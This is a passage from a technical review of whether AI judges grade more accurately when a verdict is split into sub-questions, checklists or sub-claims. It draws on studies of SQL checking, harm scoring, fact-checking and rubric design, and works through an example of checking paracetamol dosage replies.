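Dev and colleagues report that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but they measured this against weaker graders. These were GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and, on HarmBench, Prometheus, an older model that its developers had trained specially for grading. The significance tests use the same baselines, so none of them compares a split judgment directly with an overall one. On HarmBench, split grading also beat Prometheus for four of the five judges. The case against splitting therefore depends on the error figures in the table, which are clear for HarmBench and much less clear elsewhere.

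All five judges are also old by the standards of late 2026, and none is a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). Dev and colleagues left reasoning models out because they are expensive and slow, and their answers are hard to reproduce. They recommend the single rubric as the default, and suggest trying item lists when the model is small or the list is long, after checking them against the single rubric. That advice is sensible for the models they tested, but the database study, which used much newer judges, suggests that developers should repeat the comparison before applying that advice to current models.

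### Experiments in which splitting helped

The largest improvement was in a test with human checkers. Zhang and colleagues recruited 20 students who knew SQL and gave each of them two queries to check, one whole and one in blocks. Half the students saw the first query whole and the second in blocks, and the other half saw the reverse. The students rejected faulty queries in 4 of 11 cases (36 per cent) when the query was whole and in 10 of 11 (91 per cent) when it was in blocks. In 9 of those 10 rejections, they identified the defective block or one that used its output. Nobody rejected a correct query in either condition, though there were only six such cases in each.

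The faults were easy to overlook in a long query. One query was supposed to list every subject tied for the highest enrolment but kept only one. Another checked for average enrolment before high enrolment, so no subject could count as high.

This is a small study with only four faulty queries, and the split was not the only difference. As with the AI judges, each block came with a written requirement, which the students with whole queries did not get. Students also spent longer on faulty queries split into blocks, a median of 931 seconds against 486 for whole queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students who spotted the fault in a whole query could stop reading, but only four did, so this explanation applies to a minority of those students. On correct queries, students with blocks were no slower, so extra time is less likely to explain the whole effect.

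*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to the paracetamol example. It scores the harmfulness of chatbots' answers to dangerous scientific questions, replacing a single harm score with two narrower ones. Executability is how far a reader could act on the answer, and net-new risk is how much it adds to what the public can already find.

To score executability, the judge writes a ten-item checklist from the question alone. It then scores the answer on each item and rechecks low scores. Some items are essential, and failing any of them caps the executability score. To score net-new risk, the judge extracts up to ten technical claims and grades how hard each would be to find and to piece together. In both cases, a fixed rule converts the results into a level from 1 to 4, which a final call to the model may change by one.

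Li and colleagues then removed parts of this procedure to see what each contributed. They compared the scores of the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with experts' scores for 173 answers. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Version | Executability | Net-new risk |
|---|---|---|
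| Direct score | 0.548 | 0.397 |
| Direct score with search results | 0.634 | 0.608 |
| Split, without search results | 0.697 | 0.524 |
| Split, with search results | 0.764 | 0.722 |

Splitting the judgment improved agreement on both scores, with or without search results. Splitting helped more than searching for executability, where the judge mainly needs to check whether the answer contains what it should. Searching helped more for net-new risk, which makes sense because narrower questions don't give the judge information about what is publicly available.

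Li and colleagues ran these versions partly to find out whether the gain came only from calling the judge more times. They can't tell from this design, because none of the versions repeats the direct score. In the database study, repetition accounted for well over half of the extra errors caught, so it could also account for a good part of the gain here.

The human experts also agreed with each other more on the narrow scores than on overall harm. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.811 for executability, 0.768 for net-new risk and 0.568 for overall harm. Li and colleagues conclude that experts giving a single harm score must each decide privately how to weigh different dangers. That is plausible, but the instructions also differed. The overall harm scale had labels such as "Minor harm" and "Moderate harm", while the narrow scales described what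 each level meant. Fuller descriptions of overall harm might have narrowed the gap.

For the final harm score, Li and colleagues report an agreement of 0.774 with experts, compared with 0.407 for the best existing method. However, they calculated the experts' final score by applying their own formula to the experts' executability and net-new-risk scores, which favours a method that uses the same formula. Among the existing methods, splitting did not always produce higher agreement. With the same judge, StrongReject, which scores how convincing and how specific an answer is, reached 0.283, while SafetyScore, which asks for one overall score, reached 0.379.

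Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CheckEval*, found a different benefit. They replaced ratings on a scale with lists of yes/no questions for judging machine-written text, and average agreement among 12 AI judges rose by 0.45. The scores also correlated strongly with human judgments. Agreement between judges is useful to a developer who may have to switch models, but it doesn't make the verdicts right. If no question mentions liver disease, all twelve judges can agree that a dangerous reply is safe. Lee and colleagues also switched from ratings to yes/no answers when they split the judgment, and that switch may account for some of the improvement.

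### Splitting claims in fact-checking

Fact-checkers have been making this comparison for longer, because one sentence often contains several claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the main argument for splitting. If the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts the third, a judge that checks everything at once may accept the whole claim because the support outweighs the contradiction. Checking each part separately exposes the false one.

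In practice the gain from splitting can be very small. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested eight fact-checking models on sentences paired with source documents. The split version checked the facts in each sentence separately and applied the all-must-pass rule. One sentence said that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert disagreed about labour but accepted the point about weather, so one of the sentence's four facts was false.

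Balanced accuracy rose for five of the eight models and fell for three, with changes between −3.3 and +1.2 points. GPT-4 rose from 75.3 to 75.6 per cent, while the cost of running it on the test set went from $107 to $212. MiniCheck-FT5, a small model trained to check all the facts in a sentence at once, fell from 74.7 to 73.3 per cent. Splitting is meant to make a model check every fact, and MiniCheck-FT5 may have gained nothing because it already does that. But another model trained on much of the same data improved by half a point, so this explanation is far from certain.

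*MiniCheck* only tested comparing a fact with a document the judge already has. Splitting may still help with finding the right document. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) shows that the benefit of splitting can depend on whether each part of a claim comes with its own evidence. On a set of social media rumours, splitting with such matched evidence raised the F1 score (which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught) by 0.0625. When every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, the benefit almost disappeared. On another set, MMM-Fact, splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.0672.

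This also complicates the comparison, because a judge with separate evidence for each part has better evidence as well as narrower questions. A developer who splits the judgment may get both anyway, since asking about the dose separately makes it natural to look up the dose limit, which someone making an overall judgment might never do.

Two studies of claims about numbers reached opposite findings on the same benchmark. *QuanTemp* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, found that splitting helped small models trained to decide whether a text supports a claim. It reports a 31.6 per cent gain in F1 in its discussion of claims that compare quantities. Some splits were too fine and others not fine enough. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) found that yes/no sub-questions made the language models Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini worse judges, because the questions drew them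 towards side issues.

Chungkham and colleagues show that a model can make mistakes even when it judges a claim as a whole. In their example, the claim was that money sent home by Kenyans abroad had passed 400 billion shillings in 2021. One piece of evidence confirmed the figure, and another gave an equivalent amount in dollars. The model did not recognize that the amounts matched and called the evidence conflicting. They estimate that this kind of mistake affects about 34 per cent of the claims in the benchmark. A sub-question about the dollar figure might make the mistake more likely by directing the model's attention to a detail that isn't in the claim.

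They instead used the extra calls to have the model judge the whole claim several times, and a second model, trained to recognise good reasoning, picked the best attempt. An adaptive version, which did this only for claims that looked complex, performed 18.8 per cent better than a single judgment. For someone who can make ten calls per item, judging the whole claim repeatedly is therefore a serious alternative to asking ten sub-questions.

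### Why the results disagree

The effect of splitting must depend on the task as well as the judge, since the same model can gain on one task and lose on another. Most of the relevant results go against the simpler explanation that splitting helps weak judges and hinders strong ones. Item lists did help the three weaker judges on BioTAQ, but they hurt all five on TwistDNA. On HarmBench, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost far more from splitting than GPT-4.1 did. In *SciHazard*, the full split procedure with search improved agreement on executability by 0.22 to 0.26 for three judges of very different ability, including GPT-4o mini, which splitting had made much worse on HarmBench.

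A better-supported explanation is the complexity of the item. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sorting their queries into four groups by predicted difficulty. Splitting raised the share of faults caught by 12.5 and 9.7 percentage points in the two easier groups, and by 17.2 and 19.7 in the two harder ones. The small changes in *MiniCheck*, where sentences contained only two to four facts, fit this pattern. The TwistDNA results don't fit it, because splitting made the judges worse even though the records can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

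One possible reason is that splitting a database query gives the judge less to read each time, whereas with an item list it has to reread the same long record for every question. This would fit Peng and colleagues' finding that weak judges struggle with long agent records even on single criteria, and the failure of split claims without matched evidence. It remains a conjecture, because none of the experiments varied the amount of reading separately from the number of questions, and answering item by item improved the *SciHazard* judge's performance even though it reread the whole answer for each item.

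Splitting can also hide faults that arise from how the parts interact. In the database study, the overall judgment caught 13 errors that the split one missed. In one of these, an early step kept rows that had no match in another table, and a later step turned each of them into an extra line in the result. Each step looked correct in its own block. When Zhang and colleagues rejected a query if either judgment rejected it, they caught 110 faulty queries, compared with 97 using the split judgment alone, and had one or two more false alarms. A developer who is unsure which method to use can consider using both.

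Extra or altered instructions probably explain part of the increase in error from splitting on HarmBench. Metaprompting, which rewrites the rubric without splitting the judgment, raised GPT-4.1's error there from 0.098 to 0.436, far more than splitting did. On the essays it made almost no difference. HarmBench's rubric contains precise rules, for instance that very short or vague responses don't count as harmful, and a rewritten version may lose or distort them. Criteria decomposition also involved rewriting, because o4-mini produced the new criteria. The item lists kept the experts' own criteria, and with one exception they changed a judge's error by less than 0.05 in either direction. Rewriting alone can therefore raise error a lot, but Dev and colleagues didn't give a judge the rewritten criteria in a single prompt, so how much of the increase from splitting was due to rewriting is still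 a guess.

The weights may also have added error. Dev and colleagues fitted them to 85 synthetic examples, which one model wrote to match a target score and another checked, and they think the method overfitted to these examples. Their essay results are consistent with that. With the same arrangement of criteria, GPT-4.1 mini's error was 0.090 on synthetic essays and 0.142 on real ones, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku also had higher error on real essays. But synthetic essays may be easier to grade, and there is no single-rubric score on them for comparison. Dev and colleagues also don't report a run with equal weights, so nobody can yet tell whether the fitted weights or the split itself added more error.

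## Writing sub-questions that together settle the verdict

A judge can answer every sub-question correctly and still pass an unsafe reply, as in the case of the user with liver disease. Only whoever writes the questions can prevent this. For database queries, Zhang and colleagues worked out the conditions a set of questions must meet for correct answers to guarantee a correct verdict.

### When correct parts guarantee a correct whole

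In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an analyst wants the average yearly revenue from small orders of certain parts. An order is small if its quantity is below 20 per cent of the average for that part. They split the query into four blocks. The first finds the eligible parts, the second calculates the threshold for a given part, the third picks the orders below their part's threshold, and the fourth adds up the revenue. Each block has a written requirement and a description of what it receives from other blocks. A block is correct if it meets its requirement, assuming that its inputs are as described.

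If every block is correct in this sense, the whole query is correct, provided that three conditions hold:

- The blocks recompose to the original. Put back together, they return the same results as the original query on every permitted database.
- The descriptions agree. What a block assumes about its input matches the requirement on the block that produces it, and anything else it takes for granted follows from the database's rules and those requirements.
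- The requirement on the last block is the analyst's original question.

If each block meets its requirement, the next one receives the input its description specifies, and the last block correctly answers the original question. A wrong query must therefore contain at least one wrong block, which a judge who makes no mistakes will find. For instance, if the query compared every order with the average over all parts, the threshold block would not take a part as input, even though its requirement refers to a given part.

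The guarantee works in one direction only. A correct query can contain a block that fails its requirement, for example if an early block omits a filter that a later one applies. Even if the judge assesses every block perfectly, the verdict is then a false alarm. The guarantee also depends on wording. Software checks that the blocks recompose, but AI models write the requirements and descriptions, and one badly worded requirement is enough to break the second condition.

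An informal safety checklist usually fails all three conditions. The ten paracetamol questions cover ten aspects of the reply rather than dividing it into parts that make up the whole, so anything outside those aspects goes unchecked. Question 1 relies on the packet limit being right, but no other question establishes that it is right for this user. The list also has no final question about whether the reply is safe for her.

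A developer could fix this for dosage alone. The first question would be what limit applies to this user, given her medical history and what she has already taken today, and the second would be whether the reply keeps her within it. Correct answers to both settle whether the dose is safe. Safety as a whole is harder, because nobody can write down everything it requires. A final question, "given these answers, is the reply safe?", meets the third condition, but it is another overall judgment, and it is easier than the original one only if the earlier answers have settled most of what it depends on.

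Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, the list's score has zero correlation with some objective. This rules out a universal checklist, but it doesn't show that a list for one narrow task, such as judging replies about paracetamol, must fail. I read it mainly as a reason to keep each list's task narrow.

### Faults in a list

When models write the criteria, they often miss some that experts would include. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, had GLM-4.7-Flash write criteria for tasks from HealthBench and RubricBench, then checked how many of the experts' criteria it had recovered. Lists written in one go covered 52 per cent according to one AI judge and 42 per cent according to another. When the model built a tree, splitting broad topics into narrower ones, coverage rose to 57 and 44 per cent respectively.

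A tree takes more calls to the model, so Qian and colleagues also generated plain lists the same number of times. They averaged the lists' coverage, which came to 57 and 41 per cent, instead of pooling their criteria. A criterion missing from one list may appear in another, so pooling the lists might work as well as a tree.

Double counting is the opposite fault. In *OmniVerifier-C1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check whether an image matches its prompt by writing and answering sub-questions. They warn that, for a prompt about a red apple on a table, such a model may ask repeatedly whether there is an apple, and then whether the apple is a fruit. In a safety list that gives a point for each answer, asking separately whether the reply is polite, respectful and friendly would reward one quality three times. Under the all-must-pass rule, the repetition adds no weight,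 but it gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

Criteria can also interfere with each other. Chen and colleagues describe research finding that a list encourages judges to ignore whatever it leaves out, and that each added criterion creates new ways for one judgment to affect another. Suppose one criterion requires a clear warning that an overdose can damage the liver, and question 9 forbids shaming the user. A judge with both in view may mark a blunt warning as shaming, or accept a vague one because it is kind. Separate requests reduce this influence, but they can't resolve a contradiction. If one criterion requires the reply to state a dose and another forbids any dosage advice without a doctor, every reply fails. (Some criteria matter only if another one is met, which is a problem for the rule that combines them.)

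Context can go missing when a judge sees only one part. "You can take two more tablets" looks harmless by itself, but not if the user took two an hour ago. A judge can also raise a false alarm if a reply allows two more tablets "once four hours have passed" and the judge sees only the first half. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, address this problem in fact-checking by rewriting each sentence before splitting it. Their model replaces pronouns with names, identifies relations such as cause, time and negation, and then extracts sub-claims that make sense on their own. Each sub-claim must follow from the original sentence, and together they must cover every checkable fact in it.

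An easier remedy is to show the judge how the questions are grouped. Qian and colleagues grouped criteria under headings and gave the judge the headings along with each criterion. Its success at identifying exactly which criteria a reply had broken rose in all six of their tests, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. They also tried having the judge first pick out suspicious headings, then check only the criteria under those. This lowered success in all six tests, by up to 7.5 points, because when the judge wrongly skipped a heading, it missed every broken criterion under it.

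Finally, parts that are harmless separately may be harmful together. An AI agent may have permission to read a customer's file and permission to email a supplier, so a check on each action passes, even though the two actions together send private data to an outsider. Several innocuous pieces of technical information can also add up to dangerous instructions. Zhang and colleagues note that every boundary between blocks risks separating information that a judgment needs. Only a question that covers several parts at once can catch such cases. Question 3 in the paracetamol list is such a question, because each medicine may be within its own limit while the two together exceed the limit for their shared ingredient.

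### Splitting the reply or splitting the standard

All ten paracetamol questions check for something bad in the reply, so a reply can pass them all and still be unsafe because it leaves something out, such as how long to wait before the next dose. To catch omissions, the developer has to split the pharmacist's guidance or model answer into points and ask whether the reply covers each one.

Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much this choice matters. AI judges compared an answer with a reference answer and decided whether the reference supported it fully, partly or not at all. A true but incomplete answer counted as only partly supported. In one version, the judge split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference. In another, it split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered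 each one. In a third it did both, and in a fourth it assessed the answer as a whole, using a rubric that named correctness and completeness. Each version used a single model call.

The clearest differences came from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions for which a full answer must cover several readings. Of the 400 test answers, 200 were copies of the reference, and the other 200 included only the first half of the reference's list of answers.

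| Judge | Split the answer | Overall rubric | Split both | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 80.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 75.5% | 86.8% |

Splitting the reference gained 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points over the overall rubric and used 28 to 29 per cent more tokens. Splitting the answer lost 7.3 to 15.5 points against the same rubric, counting a fourth judge that tried only those two versions. It lost points because a judge that checks claims one by one finds nothing wrong with an incomplete answer whose claims are all true. GPT-4.1 recognised 16 per cent of the incomplete answers as incomplete when it split the answer and 87 per cent when it split the reference.

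The prompt for splitting the answer didn't mention completeness, but that omission doesn't seem to explain its poor results. On a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 scored 78 per cent with a version that did mention completeness, against 88 to 94 per cent with three versions of the overall rubric.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, wrong answers contradict the reference instead of omitting part of it. Splitting the answer did slightly better there than the overall rubric for all four judges, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. So the developer should split the reply to find dangerous statements and split the standard to find missing warnings.

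The large gain on ASQA should be discounted somewhat, because the incomplete answers were made by cutting the reference's list in half, and a judge that splits the reference checks for exactly this kind of omission. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand, more leniently, and accepted nine ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. Splitting the reference agreed least with those labels for every judge, though only by a few answers. When AI models had written the answers freely, judges that split the reference accepted only 16 to 38 per cent of those labelled complete, some of which may have been incomplete.

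A safety checklist built from official guidance could go wrong in the same way. If the guidance has twenty points and only four are essential for this user, asking about all twenty will block short, safe replies. The developer has to decide which omissions make a reply unsafe before turning the guidance into questions.

### Giving each question its own evidence

A well-chosen question can still mislead if the judge lacks the evidence to answer it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* reports that splitting rumours raised F1 by 0.0625 when human annotators had marked the relevant passages for each sub-claim and the model that gave the verdict also received the correct answer to each one. Other versions of the experiment removed these advantages.

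| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct answers, matched evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with correct answers, same evidence for all | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with a model's answers, matched evidence | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with a model's answers, same evidence for all | 0.434 |
| Sub-claims without answers, matched evidence | 0.549 |

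When each sub-claim had its own matched evidence, replacing the correct answers with a model's often mistaken ones lowered the result by only 0.03. When every sub-claim had the same evidence, the replacement lowered the result by 0.15, leaving it far below the result for the whole claim. The matched passages probably helped the model detect wrong answers. But matched evidence isn't enough without answers, since it then gave a worse result than not splitting the claim.

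The fall of 0.0672 on MMM-Fact, the multi-domain fact-checking set, came from a version in which the model saw the sub-claims but had no answers to them and no evidence sorted by sub-claim. This is closer to what a developer gets by asking a model to break up a claim and then giving it the same unsorted documents.

The study also compared answers from two models. One was much less accurate, but its answers led to almost the same F1 on whole claims. It answered "unverified" 35 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the better model, and the paper argues that abstaining does less damage than a confident mistake. That seems plausible, but the support is thin because, with matched evidence, the weaker model's results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 0.12).

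The practical step for the paracetamol list is to attach a source to each question: the packet for the dose, the earlier conversation for her medical history, and the ingredient lists for a second medicine. If the developer can't name a source that would settle a question, the question probably needs rewriting.

### How many questions to ask

To test the effect of the number of questions, Liu and colleagues had their image-checking model write lists of questions of different lengths for 200 test samples, and measured the average error of its final score.

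| Number of sub-questions | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 0.083 |
| 11 to 20 | 0.039 |
| 21 to 30 | 0.072 |

Short lists presumably left out requirements. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise in error on long lists to repeated and irrelevant questions, like the ones about the apple. They also saw the model break the required output format more often on long lists.

I wouldn't take 11 to 20 questions as a target for a safety checklist. The model's score was the share of questions that the image satisfied, so one false alarm on a list of twenty lowered it by only 0.05. Under the all-must-pass rule, the same false alarm blocks the reply, so a list can be longer when its answers are averaged.

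Results on fact-checking also suggest that using very many or very few sub-claims works badly. Magomere and colleagues compared ways of splitting text into sub-claims. A method that produced 22.9 sub-claims per item reached an F1 of 65.5, one that produced 1.7 reached 65.9, and their own, which produced 8.1, reached 71.8. The method with the fewest sub-claims used different models to split and check the text, so the number of sub-claims alone can't explain its score. Another method produced 8.3 sub-claims but reached only 69.8, so the content of the sub-claims matters too.

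### Refining a list automatically

Instead of fixing the number in advance, a developer can let a model keep splitting criteria until new ones stop being useful. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, call this recursive rubric decomposition. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the task and eight sample responses and proposes criteria.
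2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model treats it as too broad and splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter discards criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's, and another discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. A weighting step reduces the influence of criteria whose scores tend to rise and fall together.

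The method removes overlapping criteria or gives them less weight; it doesn't merge them. Shen and colleagues justify this with a limit on the probability that a weighted sum of criteria prefers the worse of two responses. If each criterion favours the better response by an average amount μ, with weights w and a covariance matrix Σ for the errors, the limit shrinks as this ratio grows:

(w · μ)² / (wᵀΣw).

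The ratio's numerator measures the combined signal, and its denominator measures the combined noise. Suppose three criteria are equally good, have independent errors and count equally. If each has a ratio of 1 on its own, together they have a ratio of (1 + 1 + 1)²/(1² + 1² + 1²), or 3. Listing one of them twice doubles its weight and lowers the ratio to 4²/(2² + 1² + 1²), or about 2.67, because the duplicate adds no information and makes that criterion's errors count for more.

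On 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, a test of whether AI judges can pick the better response, GPT-4o was right 55.6 per cent of the time without criteria. Its accuracy fell to 42.9 per cent with criteria that a model had written from the task alone. With the full method, accuracy was 73.3 per cent, and the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Most of that recovery came from the sample responses. Showing them to the model that wrote the criteria was enough to reach 66.8 per cent. Splitting and filtering raised this to 70.0, and the weights added the remaining 3.3 points. The quality of the samples also mattered. When they came only from GPT-4o, instead of from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method with equal weights reached only 57.4 per cent.

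For *Prosa*, a Portuguese chat benchmark, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) pruned criteria instead of splitting them. They had three AI judges apply 12,920 criteria to responses from 16 models, then dropped those that every model passed, that every model failed, that the best two models failed and the worst passed, or that got different answers in repeated runs. This removed 4,512 criteria, or 35 per cent, and widened the average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking by 47 per cent. Some widening was inevitable, since a criterion that all 16 models pass can't separate any of them.

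Both methods look for criteria that tell ordinary responses apart, which is a poor way to choose safety questions. Almost no reply will explain how to use the tablets for self-harm, so *Prosa*'s rule would delete the question that checks for this and recursive decomposition would split it, although it may be the most important question on the list. The assumption that a stronger model's response is better is also doubtful, because a stronger model can give more usable dangerous advice.

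Selecting criteria by their results can also keep ones that make no sense for the task. When Qian and colleagues chose revised criteria only by how clearly and consistently they separated sample responses, 18 per cent of the choices were invalid. Checking the criteria's meaning first removed all the invalid choices and kept part of the improvement.

### Testing a draft list with planted breaches

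A better test for a list of safety sub-questions is to take a reply that experts consider safe, change it just enough to make it unsafe in one known way, and run the list on both versions.

To test judges, Qian and colleagues made sure that a response met every expert criterion, then edited it to break one or more. A judge succeeded only if it named all the broken criteria and no others. With a single breach and each criterion judged alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 27 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 34 per cent. A judge can score this low and still catch most breaches. On a list of twelve criteria, a judge with a false-pass rate and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent on each would succeed only 28 per cent of the time (0.9^12) if its errors were independent. The developer should therefore record separately whether the right question caught the breach and which other questions raised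 false alarms.

Qian and colleagues took their breaches from the criteria, so every breach had a matching question. Such breaches work for testing a judge, but they can't reveal a coverage gap. To look for gaps, the developer needs breaches from records of past incidents or from people who haven't seen the list, such as a pharmacist asked to make the reply dangerous. These should include omissions and combinations of statements that are harmless separately.

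If no question catches a breach, a person should carefully answer the same questions about the same reply. If the person also answers "safe" to every question, the list has a gap, but if one of the questions leads them to the breach, that question is adequate and the judge missed it. If an unrelated question happens to flag the reply, that doesn't count as covering the breach.

*Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and refining criteria, has useful instructions for filling a gap. The model adds a criterion only if the current list would not penalise the omission and the missing point is concrete, such as a threshold, a caveat or a safety issue. If the point contains several independent requirements, the model writes a criterion for each.

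The same test exposes duplicate questions. The developer makes a table with a row for each breach and a column for each question, and marks which questions catch which breaches. Suppose question 1 and a new question about exceeding the packet's limit catch the same six excessive doses and nothing else. The developer can drop the new question, unless it relies on different evidence and so might catch a dose that question 1 misses. *APTER* (2026) uses a model to group overlapping criteria by their wording and mark each one to keep, modify or delete. That is a quick way to find candidates for removal, but the table shows whether they catch the same breaches.

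If a sub-question detects no breaches, the test cases may not have included the kind it was written to detect, so the developer should add one and test the question again before deleting it. The developer should then test the revised list on a new set of breaches, because its author has already fitted it to the first set.

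## Measuring the errors on each sub-question

Planted breaches also show how often the judge misses a fault that a question does cover. The developer needs both the false-pass rate and the false-alarm rate for every sub-question. She measures them by comparing the judge's answers with labels she trusts more, such as a pharmacist's answers to the same ten questions about the same replies.

Each question's false-alarm rate has to be measured on replies without the fault, and its false-pass rate on replies with it. A ten-question verdict keeps its false-alarm rate under 10 per cent only if each question's rate is about 1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a question meets that standard, the developer needs about 300 replies without the fault and no false alarms among them. Ordinary traffic supplies plenty of these, but replies with the fault are rare, so she has to plant most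 of them. If she plants only 30 excessive doses and the judge catches them all, its true false-pass rate on that question could still be as high as 9.5 per cent.

Human labels contain errors too. To test AI judges of agents' work, Peng and colleagues asked two groups, hired annotators and an internal team, to label 2,458 criteria independently. The groups agreed on 90.4 per cent, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The whole process took about 500 hours. Measured against the final labels, the humans' balanced accuracy averaged 94.5 per cent on research reports and 90.5 per cent on records of coding work. The best AI judges scored about the same, 94.7 and 89.4 per cent, even though the final labels came partly from those same humans.

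### Why one agreement figure is not enough

Published studies often report how well a judge agrees with humans as a single figure, such as macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the "pass" and "fail" answers. The compounding formulas need two rates, and very different pairs of rates can produce the same macro F1. Suppose two judges answer the same question about 200 replies, half of which have the fault, and then apply ten such questions under the all-must-pass rule.

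| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate on each question | 20% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate on each question | 0% | 20% |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Safe replies flagged by ten questions | 0% | 89% |
| Single-breach replies passed by ten questions | 20% | 0% |

Macro F1 also depends on how common the fault is in the test set. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a false-pass rate of 10 per cent scores 0.92 when half the replies have the fault and 0.69 when 2 per cent do. A judge's scores on two test sets may therefore differ even if its error rates are the same on both.

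Reliability coefficients are even harder to interpret, because they can fall without judges disagreeing more. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of AI judges mark exam answers and calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers and not between judges. It was above 0.94 for questions with published marking criteria and 0.466 for questions without them. The coefficient was lower for the second group because the judges gave almost every answer the same mark, which left little variation between answers. They disagreed about individual answers no more than usual.

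In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) found a similar problem with KR-20, a coefficient for yes/no checklists. KR-20 was 0.5223 for an AI judge's answers and 0.5231 for the correct answers, so a developer would be wrong to blame the judge for the 0.52. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the test responses differed in quality.

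Some figures cover several questions at once. OpenAI reports a "multi-policy accuracy" for gpt-oss-safeguard, its model for applying written safety policies, and counts a case as correct only if the model gets every policy right. With five policies, 95 per cent accuracy on each and independent errors, that figure would be 77 per cent. It would also be 77 per cent if the model were perfect on four policies and wrong on the fifth 23 per cent of the time. The measure is useful for judging a whole list of policies, but it can't be used to work out the error rates on any one of them. It is also stricter than scoring only the final verdict under the all-must-pass rule. If a reply breaks two policies and the model detects only one, the case counts as an error, although the verdict "unsafe" would be right.

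### How accurate AI judges are on single criteria

Despite those limits, the published figures give a rough idea of how much error to expect. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), nine experts and three AI judges graded 303 research reports against human-written criteria. With yes/no grading, the judges' macro F1 against the experts was 0.72 to 0.76. Sharma and colleagues compare this with an earlier figure of 0.709 for HealthBench.

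Adding a middle grade, "partially satisfied", lowered macro F1 to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some drop is expected, because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common grades and about 0.33 with three. But agreement was still lower after allowing for chance, so the middle grade seems to have caused real disagreement. A middle grade would also complicate the all-must-pass rule, because someone would have to decide whether a partially satisfied safety criterion passes.

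The wording of the criteria mattered about as much. Short examples raised macro F1 for yes/no grading by one to three points, but having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered the score from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Similarly, on HarmBench, rewriting the rubric increased GPT-4.1's error more than splitting it did.

Newer AI judges agree more closely with humans where the criteria are clear. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) graded coding agents against self-contained yes/no checks, after removing those that at least two of three experts had called invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. On 200 gradings, three AI judges reached a macro F1 of 0.89 to 0.94 against humans. Removing unclear criteria probably explains some of the improvement over Sharma and colleagues' figures, along with the newer judges.

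Medical criteria remain harder to judge. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive current models on 406 criteria from HealthBench. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer as most of the physicians 70 per cent of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 80 per cent. On 50 criteria that at least three physicians had judged, a physician agreed with the others about 87 per cent of the time, and Gemini almost matched that when it judged all the criteria for a reply together. Those 50 criteria came from only 20 replies, so the comparison is uncertain.

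Peng and colleagues read through the strongest judges' mistakes and found that the judges mostly either accepted partial answers or added requirements. For example, a judge might pass "leave some time between doses" when the criterion requires the reply to say how long to wait, or fail "wait four hours" because it gives no reason. Where "pass" means safe, accepting partial answers produces false passes, and adding requirements produces false alarms. GPT-5.4 tended to add requirements when it judged coding agents but accepted partial answers in research reports, so a developer can't assume that a judge that is strict on one task will be strict on hers.

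A judge is also more lenient when it doesn't have the correct answer. When Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official exam answer, marks rose by only 0.016 of full marks. When both were removed, marks rose by 0.074. A safety judge that has to work out the dose limit for itself may be too lenient in the same way.

### An audit of every line

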